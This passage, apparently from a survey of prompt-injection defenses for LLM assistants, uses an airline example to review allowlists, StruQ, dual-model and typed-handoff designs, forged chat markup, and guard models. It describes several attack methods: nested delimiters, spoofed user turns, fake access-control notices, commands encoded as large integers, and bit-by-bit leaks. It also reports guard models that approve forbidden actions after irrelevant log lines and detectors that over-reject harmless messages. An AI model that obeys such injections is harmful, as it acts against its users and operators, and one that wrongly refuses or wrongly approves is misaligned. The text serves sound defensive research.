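Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this pattern with a classifier that decides whether a message to a furniture shop's chatbot is about furniture. An attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request, and the classifier can only accept or reject the whole message. If it accepts the message, the main model receives both parts.

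In the stricter design, the developer writes an allowlist of requests. The application converts the customer's message and each listed request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then compares the message's embedding a with each request's embedding b by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If a match is close enough, the application lets the request through. An attacker may be able to craft a message that matches the wrong entry, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues presume that every entry on the list is safe to execute.

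That argument holds only if the application executes the listed request. If it instead passes the customer's wording to the model after finding a match, an attacker can add an injection to an ordinary request, just as with the topic classifier. The allowlist also rejects legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee.

### Dropping the request before the reply

Customers may want an explanation rather than a row from a database. The context-minimization pattern lets a model write one, but removes the customer's message first. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and tries to manipulate the chatbot into offering a large discount:

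1. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers.
2. The application runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the model's context.
3. The model writes the quote from the query's results, without the argument for a discount in front of it.

Anything left after the deletion can still contain an instruction. For example, if the query includes a free-text search term, that term could contain the argument for a discount.

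In a medical example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a chatbot summarizes a patient's symptoms for a doctor and later explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. Deleting the patient's message still leaves the summary, which might repeat an injection in characters that the doctor can't see. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but then the explanation can't respond to what the patient said. The chatbot could instead record the symptoms in a structured form with no open-ended text. The researchers conclude that this leaves no room for an injection in the summary and keeps most of the chatbot's usefulness, as long as a rigid format can describe the symptoms.

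These designs don't guarantee a correct answer. One of them is a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by displaying only passages from its leaflet, but a user could still persuade the model to leave out a warning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their patterns with ten worked designs rather than measured attack success rates, so the case for the patterns depends on whether the restrictions block every route of attack.

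### Structured queries

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, use the term "structured query" for a query in which the developer sends the instructions and the data separately. The model learns to follow only the instructions. Unlike a fixed field, the data part can still contain free text, and nothing limits what an attacker writes in it.

The first of StruQ's two parts is a front end, an ordinary program that joins the instructions and the data with delimiters that mark where each begins. The delimiters are reserved tokens with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. Before inserting the data, the front end deletes any text in it that spells out a delimiter, and repeats this until nothing changes. A single pass could leave a delimiter behind, because an attacker can put one delimiter inside another so that deleting the inner one completes the outer one.

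The second part is a model that has learned to use the delimiters. Chen and colleagues started with models that hadn't yet been through instruction training. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a second instruction to the data. In the last quarter, they used imitation delimiters to add a fake answer followed by a second instruction. They added nothing to examples without data. The correct output always answered only the genuine instruction.

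They tested two models on 208 tasks, mostly with an injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| A fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Injections from a public contest | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
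| Wording optimized by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Tokens optimized with gradients (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The defense had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. A judge model chose Llama's answers over a reference model's 67.2% of the time without the defense and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tried delimiters with small changes, such as a typo or a missing colon. These worked 61% to 93% of the time on the undefended models but at most 1% of the time with StruQ. The filter would have missed most of these variants, so much of the improvement must come from the training.

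"StruQ: Defending Against Prompt Injection with Structured Queries" compares its method to parameterized queries in SQL, but the model still processes instructions and data together and has only learned to treat them differently. This leaves it vulnerable to the GCG attack, which still succeeds at a high rate.

StruQ would work better for the emails that the airline's assistant fetches than for its chat. In chat, customers mix requests with facts in the same message, and Chen and colleagues doubt that chatbot users would want to mark which parts are instructions. They also didn't design StruQ to stop jailbreaks. Even in emails, it doesn't protect against false information, such as an extra night on a hotel's invoice.

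### Attacks designed to beat the training

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) later attacked StruQ with methods chosen to defeat it. They assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and knew the full prompt. GCG succeeded in 28 of 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama-3. On the remaining cases, they searched for tokens that draw the model's attention to the injected instruction, which raised the totals to 38 and 31.

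In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. The model succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested, usually by imitating instructions from the operator. They also tested Meta SecAlign, a later defense based on similar training. Its developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but a search that adapted to the defense succeeded 96% of the time.

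Such training can still make attacks harder. In *CounterSteer* (2026), SecAlign training reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 67% to 16%, though the attacker had only six rounds to improve its wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on a small Qwen model. On average across those defenses, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

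The StruQ results also come from small models, and Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that gradient-based attacks work less well on larger, newer ones. They also report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

But their own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while searching for injections, could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust. Each injection tried to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't resist it just by recognizing a dangerous request. The attacks succeeded more often against every target model when the agents used a more capable model, so a low success rate in one test may not last as attackers get better models.

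### Forged chat markup

Many of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated the operator's instructions. An attacker can make the imitation more convincing by copying the markup that separates conversation turns.

This markup usually consists of reserved tokens, with the name of the speaker's role right after each opening marker. If a hotel's email contains the characters of that marker, the tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens. The model could then identify the real speaker by looking only for the reserved token. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often also rely on writing style, as Ye and colleagues found, and on text that resembles a marker.

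Edelman and colleagues put fake user turns containing requests a real user might plausibly make into tool call results. In simple tasks involving email, calendars and bank accounts, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

They also used AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, whose injected tasks are often plainly malicious. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of these tasks when they came from a fake user turn and 28.6% when they came from the real user, so it seems to have treated the two alike. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 22.0% and 34.8%. The researchers didn't filter or alter the injected text, so these results measure how well the models resist forged markup without help from the application.

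Training against imitations of a user's writing style may not solve this. Edelman and colleagues found that a small experimental model became more vulnerable to fake markup after such training. Fine-tuning the much larger Qwen3.5-27B in this way didn't stop fake-markup attacks either.

### Why the application must filter delimiters

In some applications, an attacker can insert a real turn marker by writing out its characters. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a common program for running open models, converts those characters into the reserved token that the model learned to treat as the start of a new turn, even when they come from a tool's result.

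To measure how much reserved tokens help an attacker, researchers gave models identical text with the turn markers encoded as either reserved or ordinary tokens. In three of four open model families, using ordinary tokens reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points because the model identified the forged turn in its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the reduction rose to 50 points.

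A common tokenizer library has a setting that encodes the markers as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which shared 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 models, the setting missed the markers around tool results. An airline that uses an open model therefore has to check that the setting covers every marker the model recognizes, including those for tools.

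Deleting the characters before tokenization removes exact copies of a marker, however the tokenizer would have encoded them. The filter should cover all untrusted text and run after any normalization, because normalization can turn full-width characters into a working marker. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines applications that build prompts with a tool designed for web pages. Such tools usually convert angle brackets into harmless codes, but this doesn't affect delimiters made of hash marks or square brackets.

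A filter for exact copies still misses close substitutes. In three of the four families, Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens with internal representations close enough to a reserved token's to help an attacker. *LocalAlign* (2026) includes such fake delimiters in its tests of defenses. Because the airline can't list everything a model might treat as a marker, a filter that deletes a fixed list of markers can still miss some.

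### Text dressed as configuration

An attacker can also imitate a settings file or a system notice without using reserved markers. Nasr and colleagues describe early applications whose prompts included a line, written like a setting, that turned web browsing off. Attackers soon learned to add a line that turned it back on.

The same style works against later defenses. One such defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on its task, but Nasr and colleagues' search beat it more than 95% of the time. One successful injection looked like an access-control notice, with a label in capitals and a numbered list of steps that the agent supposedly had to complete before doing what the user had asked.

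The airline can't just delete text like this from hotels' emails, because genuine booking confirmations also contain labels, colons and numbered steps. A date field rejects a fake notice because it isn't a date, so the airline doesn't have to identify the notice as an attack.

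## Passing untrusted documents on as typed values only

The airline can give its customers a form, but it can't make every partner hotel use one. Hotels send emails, and an assistant that rebooks stranded passengers needs the information in them. Shopping assistants need reviews and coding assistants need bug reports, which are also free text that almost anyone can write.

One solution is to have a model read each email and fill in the form. A second model then acts on the completed form and never receives the email. An attacker can still write anything in the email, but only what fits in the form reaches the second model.

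### One model reads and another acts

This idea developed from a simpler one. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If an airline employee asks for a summary of a hotel's latest email, the steps are:

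1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the employee reads the summary.

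The privileged model works with names that stand for the untrusted text and never receives the text itself. An email containing an instruction to delete the inbox can spoil the summary, but the instruction never reaches the model that can delete emails.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text. An attacker who hijacks a summary can also use it to try to persuade the user directly, for example to copy private data into a website.

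### Tasks that depend on what a document says

The pattern suits tasks where the assistant only has to move text around. If the hotel writes that it has no room for a passenger who missed a connection, the assistant should look for another hotel. But the privileged model receives only the name $VAR1 in place of the email's text, so it can forward or display the email but can't base a decision on its contents.

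Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then pass it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar idea in their map-reduce pattern. In their example, an assistant finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accountants. A separate quarantined model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to the accountants, but they can't change the answer for any other file or make the assistant send something else.

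### Type-directed privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined model can send four types of values to the privileged model.

| Type | What it can hold | Example from a hotel's email |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | A whole number | Nights that the hotel will refund |
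| Float | A number with a decimal part | Price per night |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether the hotel has a room |
| Enum | One entry from a list that the developer has checked | Confirmed, cancelled, changed or unclear |

The quarantined model can also combine these values into records and short arrays (ordered lists), as long as every field has one of the four types. Jacob and colleagues call the full set of values a handoff. They enforce its schema with structured outputs, which most model providers support. The quarantined model can still store free text under a name like $VAR2, and the privileged model can use that text but not read it. If the handoff is empty, the method is the same as Willison's pattern.

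The privileged model, by contrast, can send anything to the quarantined one. Jacob and colleagues reason that an attack on the quarantined model doesn't harm the agent, because that model has no control over actions.

A good schema also needs a way to report failure. *SPA* (2026), a later design with a similar quarantined model, instructs that model to return an explicit failure value if it can't complete the task from the material supplied. Without this value, a model that reads an email with no mention of rooms would still have to answer true or false.

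### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three assistants, each with and without this protection.

The shopping assistant takes a request for a product, such as a bundle of crackers, spicy beef and cheese, and buys a match on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million real products. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. They added an injection to one review of the right product, saying that the product was banned and the assistant must leave the page. In the protected version, a quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model uses the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page, including the seller's description as free text. The design therefore protects against malicious reviewers but not malicious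 sellers.

The scheduling assistant exchanges emails with another person to agree on a meeting time. In the attack, that person replies with a request for the user's whole calendar, including event descriptions. In the protected version, a quarantined model turns the emails into a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, then either books a meeting or has a separate model write a reply proposing other times. Details such as the location stay in a named variable, which the assistant copies into the calendar without reading.

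The coding assistant fixes bugs that people reported on GitHub. The attacker adds a sentence to the report asking for an unrelated file. The protected version works in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and investigates the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the likely location of the bug.
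2. A planner receives these values and a clean copy of the code, and writes three plans for a fix in ordinary language.
3. A quarantined judge, which can read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the values and the winning plan, and fixes the bug in another clean copy.

The plans can be free text because the planner never reads the report. The clean copies matter because a hijacked quarantined agent could otherwise leave an instruction in one of the files.

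| Assistant | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected, since the injected sentences can't pass through the handoff. But Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection for each assistant, and all three injections were commands. The zeros therefore don't measure what an attacker could achieve by choosing the values in the handoff.

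### Why only bug fixing got worse

Passing on only typed values barely limits the application when a few values can hold everything the privileged model needs. For example, a scheduler needs the day and hour, which a list of slots can express completely.

The shopping result is weaker evidence. WebShop scores a purchase by how well the product matches the attributes and price in the request, and the reviews were added later. An assistant that ignored reviews might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that two scores preserve the useful information in a review. The apparent gain of 0.6 percentage points is only three more successes in 500 requests.

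Of 180 bugs, the unprotected assistant fixed 123 and the protected one fixed 81, about a third fewer. A bug report often contains an error message, an example that triggers the bug and an explanation of what should have happened. The handoff might identify an off-by-one bug in lines 40 to 52 of a file, but it can't specify whether the loop stops one step too early or too late. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the drop in fixes to the importance of natural language in these reports.

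Jacob and colleagues argue that 45.0% is still substantial because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 48.0% without protection. But Sonnet 3.7 attempted the full benchmark, while their test left out requests for new features. The fairer comparison is with the model they tested, run without protection on the same bugs. They also needed considerable testing to find a schema that worked this well, and a developer who adopts the method for a new task should expect to do similar work.

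### How much a handoff can carry

Counting the possible values in a handoff, as with the airline's form, shows how many different messages an attacker could send through it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same count to bound how much a hijacked model can leak when a fixed program restricts its output.

Two scores from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, so each review can pass on about 6.9 bits. A 500-character review carries 3,285 bits, about 475 times as many.

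| What the quarantined model returns | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 63 meeting slots | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores for a review | 121 | 6.9 |
| Category of a bug and size of the fix | 156 | 7.3 |
| One region of code, in a project with 4,000 files of 1,000 lines | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 33.9 |
| A 64-bit integer | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| An integer of any size | No limit | No limit |

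Together, twenty reviews could pass on 138 bits, as much as 21 typed characters. If an ordinary program calculates the medians first, the privileged model receives only 8.8 bits, because each of the two medians of 20 whole-number scores has 21 possible values (0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10).

The last row of the table is a gap in the argument for the method. Jacob and colleagues write that an integer can't represent a command because a command requires some free text. But computers already store text as numbers. The letters of "bag" are stored as 98, 97 and 103, and these combine into one integer:

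98 × 256² + 97 × 256 + 103 = 6,447,463

JSON sets no maximum length for a number, so if a schema says only "integer", an attacker could pass an entire message through it, encoded as a number. A 500-character message would take about 1,200 digits. A list of 500 numbers between 0 and 255 could carry the same message, although each number looks harmless on its own. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short to prevent what they call decoding attacks. Their general definition sets no range for integers, but the review scores have one, and a file number has to match a real file.

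A model that received a 1,200-digit number would probably not decode it and follow instructions hidden in it. Graves found that models rarely follow instructions encoded in invisible characters without a hint, though they do so more often when they have a code tool, as the bug-fixing agent does. But no hotel needs to refund more than a few weeks, so the airline loses nothing by limiting the number of nights to 30. With that limit, the guarantee no longer depends on how the model responds to strange numbers.

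*Twin Agent* (2026) limits the length of the message rather than its type. In one test, the agent that can act could receive a hint of up to 100 characters, or about 657 bits of printable text. In the AgentDojo test environment, the design reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed. When the researchers optimized attacks against it on coding tasks, the attacks never worked in a single step but succeeded 4.7% of the time over complete tasks. A 100-character hint can explain a bug better than a category can, but it is also long enough to contain a short command.

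### False values of the right type

Jacob and colleagues claim in the title of their 2025 paper to prevent prompt injection. Whether they do depends on which model is meant. They define prompt injection as any input that makes a model depart from its task, so an email can still inject the quarantined model. The design prevents the attacker's words from reaching the privileged model, but the attacker may still choose the values that reach it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prevent this kind of deception, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection.

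In the simplest attack, a seller posts a fake review that can get 10 out of 10 for support and relevance, either through glowing praise or through an injection that demands top marks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reasonably point out that an attacker could get the same result without an injection by writing a good review. Using the median also limits the damage. If a product has nine honest reviews, one fake can move the median only slightly, and an attacker needs ten to set it to any score. A new product with no honest reviews has no such protection, so it helps that the privileged model also receives the review count.

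This argument for the method is weaker for bug reports. An injection could make the quarantined agent point to a working security check, categorize it as "incorrect conditional logic" and mark it as code that may need to change. Every value would be valid, and the privileged agent might remove the check. The judge reads the same report, so the attacker could influence its choice of plan too. Removing the check wouldn't have counted as a successful attack in the experiment, which tested only for the unrelated file.

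*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of commands. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against agents based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then added CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025 to fix flaws in Willison's pattern.

| Protection | False data that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No added defense | 49.1% |
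| CaMeL's two separate models only | 25.0% |
| With rules on where each value may go | 23.1% |
| With rules that also track which values influenced each decision | 0% |

Separating the models halved the attacks' success rate, but many still succeeded. The attackers forged the delimiters between pieces of data, which made the quarantined model extract the wrong values. The strictest rules stopped every attack, but the researchers warn that writing a complete set of rules for a real application is much harder.

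False values can also change what an agent does without adding anything to its plan. For example, the airline's plan might be to send the passenger to the partner hotel, or to issue a hotel voucher if that hotel is full. A forged email could make the assistant issue the voucher even though the hotel has room, and the plan the airline approved permits that action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It is particularly hard to prevent in agents that operate a computer by clicking, because a rule can't distinguish harmless clicks from harmful ones without information about what is on the screen.

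The airline should therefore treat each value as a claim by whoever wrote the email. For example, it can confirm a cancellation through the hotel's booking system before paying for another room.

### Models that answer only allow or block

Some developers use the smallest possible handoff, a single bit, as a security check. A small model reads an agent's proposed action and a written policy, then returns only the probabilities of "allow" and "block". The model can't pass on an attacker's text, but it can wrongly allow a forbidden action.

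In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested seven open models in this role, mostly with simulated tool calls under six policies. One policy required the model to block any irreversible action that the user had not approved. One model, LAYA-TD, initially approved none of the forbidden actions. The researchers then added six lines from a server log, about matters such as response times and rate limits. None of the lines concerned approval or reversibility, but the model then approved 63% of the forbidden actions. Three lines of false reassurance, such as a note that the security team had approved the action, raised the rate to 70%.

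Routine text had such a large effect because the model never assigned a very high probability to either answer. In one example, the log lines reduced the probability of "block" from 0.58 to 0.48, just enough to change the answer. A stricter cutoff of 0.40 would have blocked the action in that example, but it would also have raised the share of permitted actions that the model refused from 26.0% to 70.7%.

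Sending the least certain decisions to a person didn't help much either. Across three collections of real messages, the models were on average as confident after an attack reversed their decision as they were before. Having people review about 10% of the messages only reduced wrong approvals under attack from 60% to 54%.

Option names can also be a weakness. In another test, Azizi and colleagues gave the "allow" option a misleading name but kept its correct definition. Four of the models receive the name as part of their input, and their rate of wrong approvals rose to between 93% and 100%. The strongest model in the simulated tests, Qwen2.5-7B, approved every forbidden action when the option was called "remediate". Developers who use enums should therefore write the names themselves and never take them from a document or a third party's tool.

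The researchers also tried giving the models parsed values instead of text. When the models received text, an attacker could add a note to a destination address claiming that it was an approved copy of an internal site. This worked 20% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. When a program extracted the address and discarded everything else, this attack never worked. But attacks still succeeded 20% to 50% of the time when the address itself was deceptive, beginning with the company's internal domain name but belonging to someone else.

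An ordinary program that applied the policies to the same parsed values made no errors. The researchers acknowledge that they built the simulated tool calls from such values, so a fixed rule could always give the right answer. No such rule was available for the real messages. On those tasks, the models were right only 36% to 72% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. A leading model might do much better, since the specialized models have at most 421 million parameters and the largest model in the study has about 7 billion.

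The main lesson for the airline is to use a model only for the part of the task that requires reading. A model has to work out from the email that the hotel cancelled, but once it has returned "cancelled" and a booking reference, a program can calculate the refund, and log lines or reassuring notes can't influence that calculation.

### Whether the separation survives a determined attacker

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have tested most defenses that operate outside the model only against fixed sets of attacks. The same kind of testing once made training-based defenses such as StruQ look strong. They tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. With a small Qwen model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8%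 to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, designed to get around Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The second figure may reflect a weak attack. The attackers disguised the harmful action as a routine step to get it past the part of Progent that updates its rules, and the disguise probably also made the agent less likely to carry out the action. Progent doesn't use typed handoffs, so the test is better evidence for enforcing rules outside the model in general than for this method.

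Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem is handling tasks in which untrusted text has to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if the sender of an email asks for one. Typed handoffs partly solve this problem. The scheduling assistant does almost exactly this task, and the attacker can influence only the meeting's time and description.

### What formal proofs cover

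A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to analyze small models of agents that fix their plans before reading any untrusted text. It compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in that text. An agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything that its reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

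Suppose a user wants an assistant to send their availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send only the availability doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine request would have produced the same result. Sending a password reset code as well would count as a leak.

One of the proofs applies to typed values. It shows that if no value that reaches the model can act as an instruction, the agent takes the same steps as the reference agent, whatever its plan. Dongol gives a typed interface as one way to meet this condition. But the condition also depends on the model, since no filter could protect a model that treated every value as an instruction. It is reasonable to assume the condition holds for a score from 0 to 10, but not for an integer of any length.

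The proof covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file. It also assumes a fixed plan, but the shopping and bug-fixing agents choose their next steps as they go.

Dongol finds that in a two-model design like Willison's, an injection can't add a tool call but can still leak private data by corrupting an answer. In one example, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes along with an attacker's email, and quotes the notes in a reply that the agent sends to the attacker. A system can prevent this by labeling any answer based on the notes as private and refusing to send it, but this also blocks legitimate replies that use the notes.

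Even those labels can fail when the answer is a single bit. In another example, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the labels allow them. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that seeing whether a security rule blocked an action can also reveal a bit of secret information.

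An attacker can collect a longer secret by asking repeatedly, as with a short list of permitted replies. Suppose the airline gives its quarantined model a passenger's record to help it interpret a hotel's email, and the model's true-or-false answer determines which of two standard replies the hotel receives. A booking reference holds just over 31 bits, so an attacker who controlled the hotel's account could find it with 32 emails, each asking a different yes-or-no question about it.

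Jacob and colleagues are therefore too permissive about what the quarantined model may receive. The model has no tools, but it can still leak data when outsiders can observe the decisions that its answers cause. The airline can avoid this leak by giving the quarantined model only the hotel's email and having an ordinary program compare the extracted values with the passenger's record.

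## What users lose when input is restricted

Nearly everyone who writes to the airline is honest, so honest customers bear most of the cost of a restriction. They can lose out in three ways:

- The check falsely rejects a message that the assistant could have handled, such as a lost-bag report from someone with an unusual surname.
- A task becomes impossible. For example, a text-only assistant can't assess a broken suitcase from a photo.
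- A task takes more effort, as when a customer has to type out a receipt instead of photographing it.

The airline can estimate false rejections by having staff review a sample of blocked messages. Lost tasks are harder to notice, because a customer who can't find an upload button sends nothing for the airline to log. To measure them, the airline has to compare the restricted assistant with an unrestricted one, as in the experiment where using typed values led to a third fewer bug fixes. It can measure extra effort by tracking how long customers take and how many give up halfway.

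### What people send to assistants

The share of traffic that a restriction rejects varies widely between services. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots. About 89.1% of its prompts were in French and 8.6% in English, so an English-only rule would reject 91% of them, while a rule that accepted both languages would reject 2.3%. Even a short list of accepted languages can cover most messages if the airline bases it on the languages its customers use.

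Estimates for code differ even more. According to National Review, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. But in *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that programming's share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew from about 11% at the start of 2025 to more than 50%.

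Part of the gap comes from counting tokens instead of messages. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens would correspond to roughly 20% to 25% of requests. OpenRouter also attracts developers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its usage figures exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and so probably understate technical use.

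*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collects about 57,600 prompts that developers had written into software on GitHub.

| Restriction | Where | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | ChatGPT | Users who mainly write in another language | Over 50% |
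| English only | French government site | Prompts in other languages | 91% |
| English only | Publicly shared chats | Conversations in other languages | 38% |
| English only | OpenRouter | Tokens in other languages | 17% |
| English only | Prompts in software | Prompts containing no English | 8% |
| No code | ChatGPT | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| No code | Publicly shared chats | Requests for technical help | 12% |
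| No code | OpenRouter | Tokens in programming requests | Over 50% |
| Text only | ChatGPT | Messages about images and other media | 7.8% |
| Text only | Prompts in software | Prompts that take images or audio | 2.9% |
| No pasted text | ChatGPT | Requests to edit, critique or translate the user's text | About 16% |

These are rough estimates because most of them classify input by topic, while a restriction applies to its form. For example, a question about programming may contain no code. The 7.8% figure for media, from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), includes typed requests to create a picture, which a text-only rule would allow. It may also exclude a photo of a maths problem if OpenAI classed the message as tutoring.

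The last row combines two figures from the study by Chatterji and colleagues. Writing made up 24% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and in about two-thirds of those messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied. Most other messages are short. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), the median user message was 13 tokens. A limit of a few hundred characters would therefore allow most messages but prevent nearly all work on longer documents.

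### Harmless messages with suspicious words

Restrictions that rely on a trained detector also reject harmless messages because they contain words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this mislabeling over-defense. Their examples of such words include "ignore" and "cancel", and an airline's customers often write about cancelling bookings.

They built a benchmark called NotInject to measure it:

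1. They ranked words by how often they appeared in known attacks and in ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in attacks.
2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words.
3. The model wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. People then checked that the prompts were harmless.

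In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open injection detectors on harmless prompts. Each detector classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly, so it would have wrongly rejected more than 40% of them.

Current guard models do much better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on several models that check for harmful content.

| Guard model | Rejected, one trigger word | Rejected, two | Rejected, three |
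|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group has only 113 prompts, so 0.9% is a single prompt. The comparison with 2024 also favors the newer models, because they are designed to detect harmful requests and so are less likely than an injection detector to flag the word "ignore". A model can also pass NotInject and still reject a lot of other harmless text. WildGuard wrongly rejected 5 of the 339 NotInject prompts, but in the tests of encoded requests it blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests on topics close to harmful ones.

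When detectors are combined, their errors tend to add up. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding an injection detector raised the number of NotInject prompts that a system rejected from 3 (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%).

The airline would learn more from harmless messages that resemble its own. *CAPTURE* (2025) comes closer to this by placing trigger words in harmless prompts written for particular applications, such as ones about films, shares or Python.

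### False alarms on an agent's own data

An assistant's detector also checks tool results, such as booking records, which look very different from the sentences in NotInject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on harmless tool results from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present, so every alarm was false. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's tool results.

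| Detector | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
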